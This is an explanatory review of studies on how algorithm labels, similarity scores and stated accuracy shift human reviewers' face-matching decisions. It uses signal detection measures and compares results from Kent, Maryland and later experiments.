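# How algorithm labels and scores bias human face matching

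## The reviewer's task and how bias in it is measured

Face recognition systems compare photographs of faces and estimate whether they show the same person. Passport offices, border agencies and police forces use them to check identities and to search large collections of photographs. In many of these settings a person, the reviewer, looks at the photographs and the system's output and makes the final decision. The reviewer is there partly to catch the system's mistakes. Experiments since 2018 suggest that this works less well than one would hope, because the reviewer's judgment tends to move toward the system's verdict even when it is wrong. The apparent size of this effect depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

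### From two photographs to a label

The algorithm first locates the face in each photograph and converts it into a vector, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers that describes the face. It then compares the two vectors. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used a neural network from the University of Surrey that produces 512 numbers per face and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a and b:

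similarity score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0 and opposite vectors score −1. The system labels a pair "same person" if this similarity score reaches a threshold and "different people" if it falls below. The Surrey network's threshold is 0.40.

The operator of a system can adjust its threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches (two different people declared to be the same person) but rejects more genuine pairs. Frontex, the European border agency, requires automated gates to accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatches and reject fewer than 5% of true matches, according to Carragher and Hancock's summary of its rules.

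A similarity score is easy to misread as a probability. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, ran 78 pairs through a network with a threshold of 0.40. Pairs of different people (mismatch pairs) scored between −0.12 and 0.39, and pairs of the same person (match pairs) between 0.42 and 0.84. A score of 0.50 in that set therefore did not mean a 50% chance of a match, since every pair above 0.40 was a match. The label also leaves out information, because a pair at 0.42 and a pair at 0.84 are both labelled "same person".

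### Where the reviewer comes in

One common arrangement is one-to-one matching. At an airport e-gate, software compares the photograph stored in the traveller's passport with one taken at the gate. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, describe the job of the officer who supervises the gates. A screen shows the officer how well each traveller matches the passport and flags possible mismatches. The officer must handle cases the system cannot resolve, and is also supposed to stop impostors it has accepted and let through genuine travellers it has refused.

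The reviewer's task is different in a database search, where the algorithm compares one photograph with every photograph on file and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the version that Australian passport staff use to find people applying under a second name. The software returns eight faces whether or not the applicant is among them, so "none of these" is often the right answer, and the wrong faces are the closest lookalikes in a database of more than a million photographs. Students answered correctly on only 45% of lists for adult applicants. Passport staff who used the software at work did no better, but a small group of specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. Carragher and Hancock cite later work by Heyer and colleagues (2018),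 in which both novices and professionals made more errors on longer lists.

Most of the research on labels uses one-to-one matching, which is easier than reviewing a list but still hard when the faces are unfamiliar. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) puts the average person's error rate at 10–30%, depending on the test, and Hua and colleagues (2025) put it at 20–30%. Experience alone does not seem to reduce these errors. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with live card-bearers and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. They also did no better than the general population on a standard test. Hua and colleagues still describe the field this way, with trained facial examiners as the exception.

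### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

The term "automation bias" comes from research on aviation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People showing this bias rely on the machine's output instead of checking the evidence, or favour the output over evidence that contradicts it.

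In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka distinguishes two errors people make with automated aids. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary information. In one of her experiments, 80 students monitored gauges and a map on a flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. The students knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not, yet they followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six. Despite these errors, the aided group did better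 overall, with about 89 correct responses per 100 events against 84 for the unaided group.

Skitka could compare omission errors between the groups but not commission errors, because the group without an aid had no bad instructions to follow. Face matching avoids this problem because a reviewer can mistake two strangers for one person without a machine. Researchers can measure how often that happens and subtract it from the error rate with a machine.

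Parasuraman and Manzey later reviewed this literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and they linked it to attention, since people who trust an aid look less closely at everything else. The measures below can test whether that explanation holds for faces.

Moving toward a label can be rational. If a system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 75% of the time, the reviewer should give its verdict considerable weight. The errors are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. One reviewer can make both in a single session. Carragher and Hancock found that volunteers overruled many correct labels and also accepted wrong ones. Measuring only how often reviewers agree with the system would not reveal both errors.

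### Sensitivity and criterion

Percentage correct is a poor measure of bias because a label can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. A "same" label may help a reviewer recognise match pairs but also lead the reviewer to accept mismatch pairs, and the two effects can cancel out.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this by splitting performance into two numbers. It assumes that each pair of faces produces some internal impression of likeness, and that the reviewer answers "same" when the impression is strong enough. The calculation needs the hit rate, which is the share of match pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and the false alarm rate, which is the share of mismatch pairs that the reviewer calls "same". The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is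 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Sensitivity, d', measures how well the reviewer tells match pairs from mismatch pairs. Zero is chance performance, and a fall means the reviewer is extracting less information from the faces. The criterion, c, measures how much likeness the reviewer requires before answering "same". It is zero when the reviewer favors neither answer, positive when they lean toward "different" and negative when they lean toward "same". A fall in c therefore means the reviewer answers "same" more readily, but it doesn't imply any change in how well they tell the pairs apart.

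The baseline row comes from the control group in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), whose volunteers saw no labels and had a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 19%. The other two rows are invented to show two different effects a "same" label could have.

| Case | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Correct, if half the pairs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
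| No label (Howard and colleagues) | 70% | 19% | 1.40 | 0.18 | 75.5% |
| Invented: the label lowers the criterion | 80% | 29% | 1.39 | −0.14 | 75.5% |
| Invented: the label distracts from the faces | 62% | 26% | 0.95 | 0.17 | 68% |

In the second row, the reviewer accepts 29 impostors in 100 instead of 19, but overall accuracy is the same. Only the criterion shows the change. In the third row, sensitivity drops and the criterion stays the same, as one would expect if labels drew attention away from the photographs. Howard and colleagues used this contrast to test the attention explanation against the alternative that labels change how alike two faces must look for people to accept them as a match.

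If a reviewer gets every match pair right, the formulas don't give a finite score, because the hit rate is 100% and z is infinite. This happens often when there are few pairs per person. Howard and colleagues, who had 12 pairs, therefore calculated d' and c from group averages. Carragher and Hancock had 84 pairs in each half of their task and applied a small correction to extreme scores.

### Three ways to run the experiment

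Howard and colleagues printed two versions of their questionnaire, which labelled each pair of faces "same person" for half of the readers who saw labels and "different people" for the other half. Because the faces were identical in both versions, any systematic difference in the answers must come from the label. Fysh and Bindemann similarly rotated labels across 15 versions of their task, so that each of 210 pairs appeared with a correct label, a wrong label and the label "unresolved".

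Rotating labels in this way makes the task less realistic, because researchers have to make many of the labels wrong. Half were wrong in Howard and colleagues' questionnaire, and 20% were wrong in Fysh and Bindemann's task, where another 20% were unresolved. People may well give less weight to such an inaccurate system than to a good one. Comparing responses to "same" and "different" labels also shows only the total difference between the two. To measure how much each label contributed, researchers need a group that sees no labels.

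Carragher and Hancock compared people who had a system's help with people who did not. Everyone first judged 84 pairs of faces alone. For the next 84, one group saw the decisions of a simulated system, built from the Surrey network's scores with errors added, and the other group saw the word "offline". This design shows whether people do better with the aid than without it, and whether they do as well as the system would alone.

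The unaided group matters because people change over a long session even without labels. In the first of these experiments, the average criterion fell from 0.36 to 0.20 between the two halves. The drop was about equal in both groups, so the labels did not cause it. Had the researchers tested only aided volunteers, they might have concluded that labels make people readier to say "same".

Hua and colleagues asked each volunteer for an answer, then displayed that answer beside the system's label and asked for a final one. This lets the researchers compare each reviewer's answers before and after the label, and see which decisions changed and in which direction. Changing a right answer to a wrong one after a wrong label is over-reliance, and keeping a wrong answer after a correct label is under-reliance.

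A raw count of flips can still be a misleading measure of bias. A reviewer can only switch to the system's answer after first disagreeing with it, so people who start out less accurate have more chances to switch to an accurate system's answer. Answering before seeing the system's verdict may also change the reviewer's behaviour, because someone who has committed to an answer might defend it, while an officer who sees the face and verdict together has no earlier answer to defend. Some reviewers might also change their answers without seeing a label, so a study needs a comparison group that answers twice and sees none.

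### Why the wrongly labelled pairs are a bad comparison

Comparing accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs with accuracy on correctly labelled ones exaggerates the harm of wrong labels when the system is realistic. Real algorithms err on pairs close to the threshold, where strangers look alike or photographs of one person look different, and people may well find these pairs harder too, even without labels. Simulated systems copy this pattern. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the mismatch pairs that received wrong labels had scores of 0.28, 0.35 and 0.39, against an average of 0.15 for all mismatch pairs.

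Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided reviewers get 80% of ordinary pairs and 60% of near-threshold pairs right. With labels that are correct on the ordinary pairs and wrong on the near-threshold pairs, their accuracy becomes 88% and 50%. The wrong labels therefore lowered accuracy by 10 points. The 38-point gap between the two sets overstates that effect, because it also includes the 20-point gap that existed without labels and the 8 points that correct labels added on the ordinary pairs.

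That last component inflates the gap even when difficulty is balanced. In Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment, accuracy on match pairs was 81% with correct labels, 72% with wrong ones, and 76% with "unresolved" labels, the study's closest equivalent to no verdict. Relative to "unresolved", wrong labels therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 4 points and correct labels raised it by roughly 5. This split is only suggestive, because neither effect was statistically reliable with 30 students, and an "unresolved" label may itself lead people to think a pair is difficult.

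A fair measure of a label's effect compares answers on the same pair with and without the label. In the before-and-after design, the answer without the label is the reviewer's own first answer. Carragher and Hancock could get it from other volunteers, because each pair appeared in the unaided half for some people and in the aided half for others. In their first experiment, accuracy on wrongly labelled mismatch pairs fell by 14.8 points in the aided group and by 2.6 points in the unaided group, which saw "offline", so the label lowered accuracy by about 12 points. On wrongly labelled match pairs, accuracy fell by 5.0 points in the aided group and rose by 5.2 in the unaided group, a difference of about 10 points. The system was right 97.6% of the time, so these estimates rest on only four pairs of faces, two of each kind. On one of the match pairs, accuracy rose slightly despite the wrong label.

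## How a "same" or "different" label shifts the judgment

Two early studies showed that reviewers lean toward the answer on a label, even when it comes without a score or explanation. Fysh and Bindemann published three experiments in 2018, each with 30 students, and Howard and colleagues followed in 2020 with several hundred volunteers from Maryland. The researchers disagreed about why the labels had this effect. In 2025, Hua and colleagues still described the two studies together as preliminary evidence of bias.

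### Told to ignore the labels, told to check them

Students in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments compared a studio portrait with a student ID photograph, in which lighting, pose and expression varied. Only 15 of the 210 pairs showed two different people, because impostors are rare at a border. A label in the corner of the screen marked each pair as "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. "Unresolved" represented the cases that an e-gate leaves to its human supervisor.

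Overall, 60% of the labels were correct and 20% were wrong, so a "same" or "different" label was right three times in four. The students were about as accurate on their own. When the label was "unresolved" in the first experiment, they answered correctly on 76% of match pairs and 63% of mismatch pairs. Giving some weight to the labels would have been reasonable if the researchers had not asked the students to ignore them.

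The instructions for the first experiment told students to ignore the labels because, although most were correct, some were not. The students did not fully ignore them. Their accuracy on match pairs was nine percentage points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones, and on mismatch pairs it fell from 69% to 61%.

In the second experiment, the researchers showed new students the same faces and labels and again warned them that some labels were wrong. Instead of telling them to ignore the labels, they asked them to check each pair carefully before deciding. The gap in accuracy between correctly and wrongly labelled pairs roughly doubled, to 19 percentage points on match pairs (85% against 66%) and 22 on mismatch pairs (70% against 48%). However, accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs did not differ reliably between the two experiments after correction for multiple comparisons, so the larger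 gap does not establish that the instruction to ignore labels had halved their effect.

In the second experiment, a correct "different" label barely helped on mismatch pairs, where accuracy was 70% with it and 69% under "unresolved". A wrong "same" label lowered accuracy by 21 points. With correct and wrong labels weighted three to one, as they occurred, average accuracy was about 65% on mismatch pairs, slightly worse than under "unresolved", and about 80% on match pairs, against 74% under "unresolved". The labels therefore made students better at accepting match pairs and, if anything, worse at detecting mismatches. The mismatch figures are uncertain, though, because each student saw only three mismatch pairs with a wrong label and three with an "unresolved" one.

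### After 140 pairs without a wrong label

Students in the second experiment had also overruled 15% of correct labels on match pairs and 30% on mismatch pairs. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that obviously wrong labels early in the session had led students to disregard the labels. In the third experiment, they therefore removed every wrong label from the first two blocks of 70 pairs. During the first block, students also learned after each answer whether they were right, while the faces and the label were still on the screen. The usual proportion of wrong labels returned in the third block.

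The figures for that last block appear in Fysh's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Time Pressure and Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, which includes the second and third experiments. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Match pairs: correct label | Match pairs: unresolved | Match pairs: wrong label | Mismatch pairs: correct label | Mismatch pairs: unresolved | Mismatch pairs: wrong label |
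|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ignore the labels | 81% | 76% | 72% | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| 2: check each pair | 85% | 74% | 66% | 70% | 69% | 48% |
| 3: last block, after feedback | 94% | 85% | 62% | 70% | 37% | 23% |

The last row has by far the largest gaps, 32 points on match pairs and 47 on mismatch pairs. Their exact sizes are uncertain because the thesis and the article both give them as 25 and 39 points, which does not fit these percentages. The 23% is also imprecise because each of the 30 students saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch pair in that block. About seven of them correctly judged that their pair showed different people.

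The feedback may not have caused this. Fysh and Bindemann found lower accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs in this last block than in the first experiment, and took it as a sign that trust in the labels makes their errors harder to catch. But they compared the last third of one session with the whole of another, and people tend to drift toward answering "same" during a long session. In another of Fysh's experiments, which used no labels, accuracy on mismatch pairs fell from 74% in the first block to 57% in the last. Drift could also explain why students in the last block of the third experiment caught only 37% of mismatch pairs labelled "unresolved", which gave them no verdict to follow. Feedback may also have taught them that 13 pairs in every 14 were matches.

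The thesis offers a better comparison, using an experiment that the article leaves out. In that experiment, Fysh removed the wrong labels from the first block only and gave no feedback. In that block, students who received feedback did better on correctly labelled match pairs than students who did not. By the final block, accuracy did not differ reliably between the two experiments, either overall or for any kind of label. Feedback therefore probably made students follow correct labels more often, but it is unclear whether it made them worse at catching wrong ones.

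### The same faces under opposite labels

Howard and colleagues used a shorter task and many more people. In May 2019 they gave paper questionnaires to 376 paid volunteers at the end of a larger trial of biometric equipment. They excluded 33 who got a pair of celebrity faces wrong, which left 343. Of these, 120 saw no labels, 120 saw labels attributed to a human and 103 saw labels attributed to a computer.

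The 12 pairs that counted were deliberately difficult. The researchers used a commercial algorithm's scores to pick the hardest pairs from the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test of unfamiliar face matching. They added pairs of African American faces from another collection so that the faces better resembled the volunteers. Half of the pairs showed the same person. Each pair had its own page. Labeled pages had either a green background with the words "same person" or an orange background with the words "different people". Of the volunteers who saw labels, half saw a given pair labeled "same person" and half saw it labeled "different people".

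Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from −3 (absolutely certain that these are different people) through 0 (not sure) to 3 (absolutely certain that this is the same person). For the main analysis, the researchers counted answers of 1 and above as "same" and all others, including "not sure", as "different".

Volunteers wrongly judged 25% of mismatched pairs to be the same person under a "same" label and 17% under a "different" label. They correctly identified 72% of matching pairs under "same" and 66% under "different". Both differences were statistically reliable. Overall accuracy was similar, at 73% under "same", 75% under "different" and 75% in the group without labels.

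Putting these rates into the formulas for sensitivity and criterion shows what changed. For the "same" label:

z(0.72) = 0.583 and z(0.25) = −0.674

d' = 0.583 − (−0.674) = 1.26

c = −[0.583 + (−0.674)] / 2 = 0.05

For the "different" label:

z(0.66) = 0.412 and z(0.17) = −0.954

d' = 0.412 − (−0.954) = 1.37

c = −[0.412 + (−0.954)] / 2 = 0.27

Howard and colleagues used unrounded rates to calculate a sensitivity (d′) of 1.24 and a criterion (c) of 0.05 for pairs labelled "same", and 1.38 and 0.27 for pairs labelled "different". Volunteers therefore required 0.22 standard deviations more likeness to accept a pair as a match when it was labelled "different" than when it was labelled "same". The group without labels had a criterion of 0.16, halfway between the two.

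The 95% interval for the criterion is −0.03 to 0.13 under "same" labels and 0.19 to 0.36 under "different" labels, so the two do not overlap. The interval for the group without labels, 0.07 to 0.26, overlaps both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two labels have different effects, but weaker evidence of how much each one contributes. Either label could account for most of the difference.

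### Distraction or a lower bar

Fysh and Bindemann suggested attention as one explanation. Faces normally hold people's attention well, but earlier research had found that people can turn to other objects when that helps with the task. The researchers thought it possible that in the last block of their third experiment, students who had just seen 140 pairs without a wrong label might have started reading the labels instead of studying the faces.

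Howard and colleagues considered a general explanation of the label effect which implies that d', a measure of how well reviewers tell matching from non-matching faces, should fall. They reported that d' did not change and only the criterion, the likeness reviewers require to call a pair a match, moved. In their view, reviewers see the faces as well as before but require less likeness when the label is "same".

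There is good evidence that the criterion moved, but weaker evidence that sensitivity stayed the same, because that claim relies on overlapping intervals. Sensitivity was 1.24 (interval 1.09 to 1.38) under "same" labels and 1.39 (1.24 to 1.55) in the group without labels. This overlap does not prove that the two values are equal, because intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the values is statistically reliable.

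Sensitivity was 0.15 lower with "same" labels than without labels, and the widths of the intervals imply a margin of about 0.21 either side of that difference. By this rough calculation, the true loss could be zero or as high as 0.36, about a quarter of the sensitivity people had without labels. To show that labels do not affect sensitivity, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a loss is negligible and then test enough people to rule out anything larger. Howard and colleagues did not run such a test.

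Another of the study's results makes the criterion account more convincing than the intervals do. Sensitivity under "different" labels was 1.38, practically the same as with no labels, so the loss appeared only under "same" labels. That is hard to explain by distraction, because an orange page with a verdict on it should be about as distracting as a green one.

The other result uses the whole seven-point scale. Counting answers of 1 and above as "same" puts the dividing line at one of the six gaps between neighbouring answers. Putting it at each gap in turn, and plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate, gives a curve. If reviewers lose sensitivity, the whole curve moves toward the diagonal line that represents guessing, whereas if only their criterion changes, the points move along the same curve. Howard and colleagues found that the points from all three conditions fell along one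 curve, and that the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance, varied by less than 0.02.

Fysh and Bindemann's data can also help settle the question, but only after being rearranged. For the second experiment, Fysh reports a d' of 1.73 on correctly labelled pairs and 0.41 on wrongly labelled ones. The wrongly labelled pairs are match pairs labelled "different" and mismatch pairs labelled "same". A reviewer whose criterion moves with the label will reject more of those match pairs and accept more of those mismatch pairs, so the calculated d' drops even if the reviewer studies every face as carefully as before and loses no sensitivity.

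Grouping the answers by the wording of the label avoids this problem. Under "same" labels, the hit rate comes from correctly labelled match pairs and the false alarm rate from wrongly labelled mismatch pairs. Under "different" labels, the hit rate comes from wrongly labelled match pairs and the false alarm rate from correctly labelled mismatch pairs. The d' and c values below for the three Kent experiments are calculated from the rounded percentages in the previous table.

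| Study | Label | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, experiment 1 | "same" | 81% | 39% | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| | "different" | 72% | 31% | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, experiment 2 | "same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| | "different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, experiment 3, last block | "same" | 94% | 77% | 0.82 | −1.15 |
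| | "different" | 62% | 30% | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Howard and colleagues | "same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| | "different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Within each Kent experiment, sensitivity is almost the same under both labels, while the criterion differs by 0.26, 0.60 and 1.26. The smallest difference, from students who were trying to ignore the labels, is close to the 0.22 found in Maryland. The data behind the attention explanation therefore fit the criterion explanation fairly well. But these data are averages over small groups, and the 77% false alarm rate again depends on one pair per student.

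This comparison could miss a distraction that both labels cause equally. Only a condition without labels would reveal it, and the Kent experiments had none. The closest is the "unresolved" label, for which the same calculation gives a d' of 1.04, 1.14 and 0.70. These values are sometimes above and sometimes below those for "same" and "different", so there is no sign that those two labels distract people more than "unresolved" does. Sensitivity was lower under every label in the last block of the third experiment. People may have been paying less attention to the faces by then, or they may have been tired after 140 pairs.

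The Maryland results also do not rule out the possibility, originally raised by Fysh and Bindemann, that people read the label and skip the faces. Howard and colleagues' volunteers had little reason to do this, because they judged only 12 pairs, had unlimited time and received no feedback that might have built trust in the labels. Someone who has watched a system be right all morning has more reason to do it. Neither study recorded where people looked.

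The criterion explanation has better support for now, and at least one later result fits it. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave people either an algorithm's similarity score or only its verdict. The two groups were equally accurate, but people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". This result compares a verdict with a score rather than with no help, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

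### How far the answers move

Howard and colleagues give two sizes for the shift that seem inconsistent. When they averaged the answers for each pair of faces, a "same" label raised the average by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale compared with a "different" label. This shift was statistically reliable for the 12 pairs as a whole and for six of them individually. But they also write that labels moved judgments by "a full step" on the scale, which would be one point.

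The second figure describes only the middle of the curve. People who saw a "same" label answered "somewhat certain this is the same person" or higher about as often as people who saw a "different" label answered "not sure" or higher. Changing the label there has about the same effect as moving the dividing line by one answer.

Only a few answers need to change to produce this. The hit rate was 72% under "same" labels and 66% under "different" labels, and the false alarm rates were 25% and 17%. If the step is exact, then under "different" labels only about 6% of answers on match pairs and 8% on mismatch pairs were "not sure". That category is narrow, so a modest shift in the criterion is enough to cross it. The average shift of 0.39 includes answers from people who were certain either way and may not have moved at all. It would result if 39 of every 100 answers moved by one point and the rest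 did not change.

The better figure for the effect on a typical answer is 0.39. The full step matters when a reviewer is unsure, since going from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person" can turn a referral into an acceptance. Howard and some of his co-authors took care to avoid this effect in later work. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 801 untrained volunteers catch an algorithm's false matches, using the same seven-point scale. The researchers did not show the volunteers the algorithm's decisions, to get an unbiased measure of their own ability.

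### When the label comes from a person

At the start of the questionnaire, Howard and colleagues asked one group of volunteers whether they trusted a computer to identify a person, another whether they trusted a human to do so, and the group without labels whether they trusted themselves. Similar shares trusted a computer (56%) and a human (53%), while 73% trusted themselves. More volunteers expressed outright distrust of a human (18%) than of a computer (8%).

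This had no visible effect on how much the labels shifted judgments. When the labels were attributed to a computer, the hit rate was 5.8 percentage points higher with a "same" label than with a "different" one, and the false match rate was 8.7 points higher. When they were attributed to a human, the differences were 5.2 and 8.3 points.

In the research covered by Biometric Update's 2020 trade press report, *research volunteers throw humans under the facial recognition bus*, volunteers' answers followed the algorithm and the other human about equally. The report claimed that people are more willing to go along with an algorithm than with another human, which confuses what the volunteers said about trust with what they did.

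"About equally" needs some qualification, because the experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference between sources. Each volunteer saw about three mismatch pairs under each label. If the answers are treated as independent, the difference between the computer's and the human's influence on false matches has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, which is as large as the effect itself. Labels from a computer could therefore be much more or less persuasive than labels from a person without this experiment detecting it.

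Still, it gives no reason to think that the effect is specific to automation. That would require evidence that a computer's labels shift judgments more than labels from a person whom reviewers believe to be equally accurate. Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias, which refers to automated cues, fits well enough when a reviewer follows an algorithm's wrong label, but the reviewer might also have followed the same label from a colleague. Forensic science researchers study the influence of other people's conclusions as contextual bias. For example, fingerprint examiners often changed their earlier decision that two prints matched after learning that someone else had matched them in error.

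More recent work found that human verdicts also influence face judgments. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short CCTV-style videos and then asked whether a new face was the person in the video. Some videos came with a verdict attributed to a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional ability to recognise faces. When the person was in the video and the verdict was a match, participants were more accurate, more confident and quicker to answer. The task tested memory as well as matching. No verdicts were attributed to a computer, so the results cannot show whether a human or a computer verdict would have had more influence.

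## How the algorithm's real and stated accuracy changes reliance

In the two early studies, a "same" or "different" label was right between half and three quarters of the time, so a reviewer who ignored the labels lost little accuracy. Good systems are now much more accurate than the average person on clear photographs, and ignoring one can lead to many more errors. Carragher and Hancock's experiments in 2022 and a German study in 2026 tested how far people follow a system more accurate than they are, and whether what they know about its accuracy makes a difference.

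### When following the label is the more accurate policy

Suppose a system's labels are right 92.5% of the time and the reviewer, working alone, is right 75% of the time. The label is then right about 12 times for every time it is wrong (0.925 / 0.075), and the reviewer three times (0.75 / 0.25). Suppose also that half the pairs match, that both sources err equally often on match and mismatch pairs, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

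label right, reviewer wrong: 0.925 × 0.25 = 0.231

label wrong, reviewer right: 0.075 × 0.75 = 0.056

When the reviewer and the label disagree, the label is therefore right about four times out of five. A reviewer who always followed the label would be right 92.5% of the time, and one who overruled it whenever they disagreed would be right 75% of the time.

The best policy is slightly different from following every label, because 75% is only an average and the reviewer will be much surer of some pairs than of others. Overruling pays when the faces alone give odds of more than 12 to 1 against the label. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out this rule for automated aids in general. If a "same" label is right with probability p, the reviewer should answer "same" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

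β = (1 − p) / p

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a match pair would produce that impression of likeness than a mismatch pair would. With p at 0.925, β is 0.081, or 1 in 12.3. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by d' converts it into the criterion, c. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time and favours neither answer has a d' of 1.35, so the best criterion after a "same" label is

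c = ln(0.081) / 1.35 = −1.86

and after a "different" label it is +1.86. The two differ by 3.7, whereas the labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment, which were right only half the time, moved the criterion by 0.22.

In 1,000 pairs, this ideal reviewer would overrule 5 of the 925 correct labels and 9 of the 75 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 92.5% to 92.9%. The other 66 wrong labels would go through, so a reviewer who maximises accuracy will look negligent to an employer who wants reviewers to catch the system's mistakes.

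The calculation gives the two kinds of error equal weight. If accepting an impostor is much worse than delaying a genuine traveller, the reviewer should require a closer likeness after a "same" label than the formula gives. Impostors are rare, however, which makes a "same" label more likely to be right and is a reason to require less likeness.

### Volunteers with a better matcher beside them

Carragher and Hancock used the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, which has 168 pairs of photographs taken on different days in uncontrolled conditions. Both people and older algorithms had found the pairs hard. The Surrey network got every pair right, so the researchers simulated less accurate systems by reversing some of its labels, usually on the pairs closest to the threshold.

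The volunteers were members of the public in Britain, recruited online. In every experiment, the researchers asked them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong, and in most, the researchers also told them exactly how accurate it would be. The table leaves out one experiment, in which a similarity score accompanied each label. "Unaided" is the volunteers' accuracy in the first half of the task, and "aided" is the same people's accuracy in the second half. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

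| Experiment | What volunteers knew about accuracy | System alone | Unaided | Aided | Correct labels overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 97.6% | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 14–17% |
| 2a, accurate system | 92.9% | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 10–17% |
| 2b, accurate system | right on "most" pairs | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 13–20% |
| 2a, poor system | 54.8% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 0–48% |
| 2b, poor system | right on "most" pairs | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0–46% |
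| 3, errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 8–19% |
| 3, errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 8–19% |

Every accurate system improved people's accuracy, by seven or eight percentage points, while accuracy in the unaided groups changed by little more than one point at most. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, here the average gain divided by the standard deviation of people's gains) ranged from 0.73 to 1.46. The largest came from the experiment with the similarity score; with labels alone, the largest was 1.00.

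In every case, the volunteers would have done even better by copying the system's answers. In the first experiment, they scored 14 percentage points below the system, although they knew it would be right on 97.6% of pairs. Volunteers who had the system's help were about 83% accurate whether the system was right 90.5% or 97.6% of the time.

Carragher and Hancock do not report the share of correct labels that people overruled, but it can be estimated from the averages. In the first experiment, the average volunteer made 13.9 mistakes on 84 pairs, and the system made two. If volunteers accepted both wrong labels, their other 11.9 mistakes came from overruling correct labels, which is 14% of the 82 correct ones. If they caught both wrong labels, the share is 17%. An ideal reviewer using a 92.5% accurate system would overrule about 0.5% of correct labels. By this measure, under-reliance reduced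 these volunteers' accuracy far more than over-reliance did, because only two of the system's labels were wrong.

Correct labels helped most on the pairs that people found hardest. Across pairs, the correlation between unaided accuracy and the later change in accuracy was −0.70 with correct labels and −0.36 in the group that saw no labels. Some negative correlation is unavoidable, since a pair that everyone gets right has no room to improve and an unusually low result tends to rise on a second measurement. But the difference between the two correlations was statistically reliable, so the labels must account for part of the pattern.

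Later studies had the same main result. In 2025, Hua and colleagues found that the average volunteer aided by a simulated system was less accurate than the system alone, because volunteers overturned some correct labels and failed to correct some wrong ones.

### How inefficient is that?

A shortfall of 14 points is hard to judge without knowing how well a sensible reviewer could do. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data from all five experiments. They compared the volunteers' performance with statistical models of how two decision makers might combine their judgments, ranging from very efficient to very inefficient. The volunteers' performance was closest to that of the least efficient models.

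Bartlett and McCarley describe such models in detail. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the averages from the first experiment, in which d' was 1.67 for unaided volunteers and 3.96 for the system.

| Strategy | What the reviewer does | Predicted d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the system's evidence with their own, giving more weight to the better source | 4.30 |
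| Contingent criterion | Moves the criterion by the best amount after each label | 3.99 |
| Best decides | Always follows the more accurate of the two | 3.96 |
| Probability matching | Adopts the label on 97.6% of pairs, the system's accuracy, and answers alone on the rest | 3.81 |
| Coin flip | Tosses a coin whenever the two disagree | 2.43 |
| Actual volunteers | | 2.34 |

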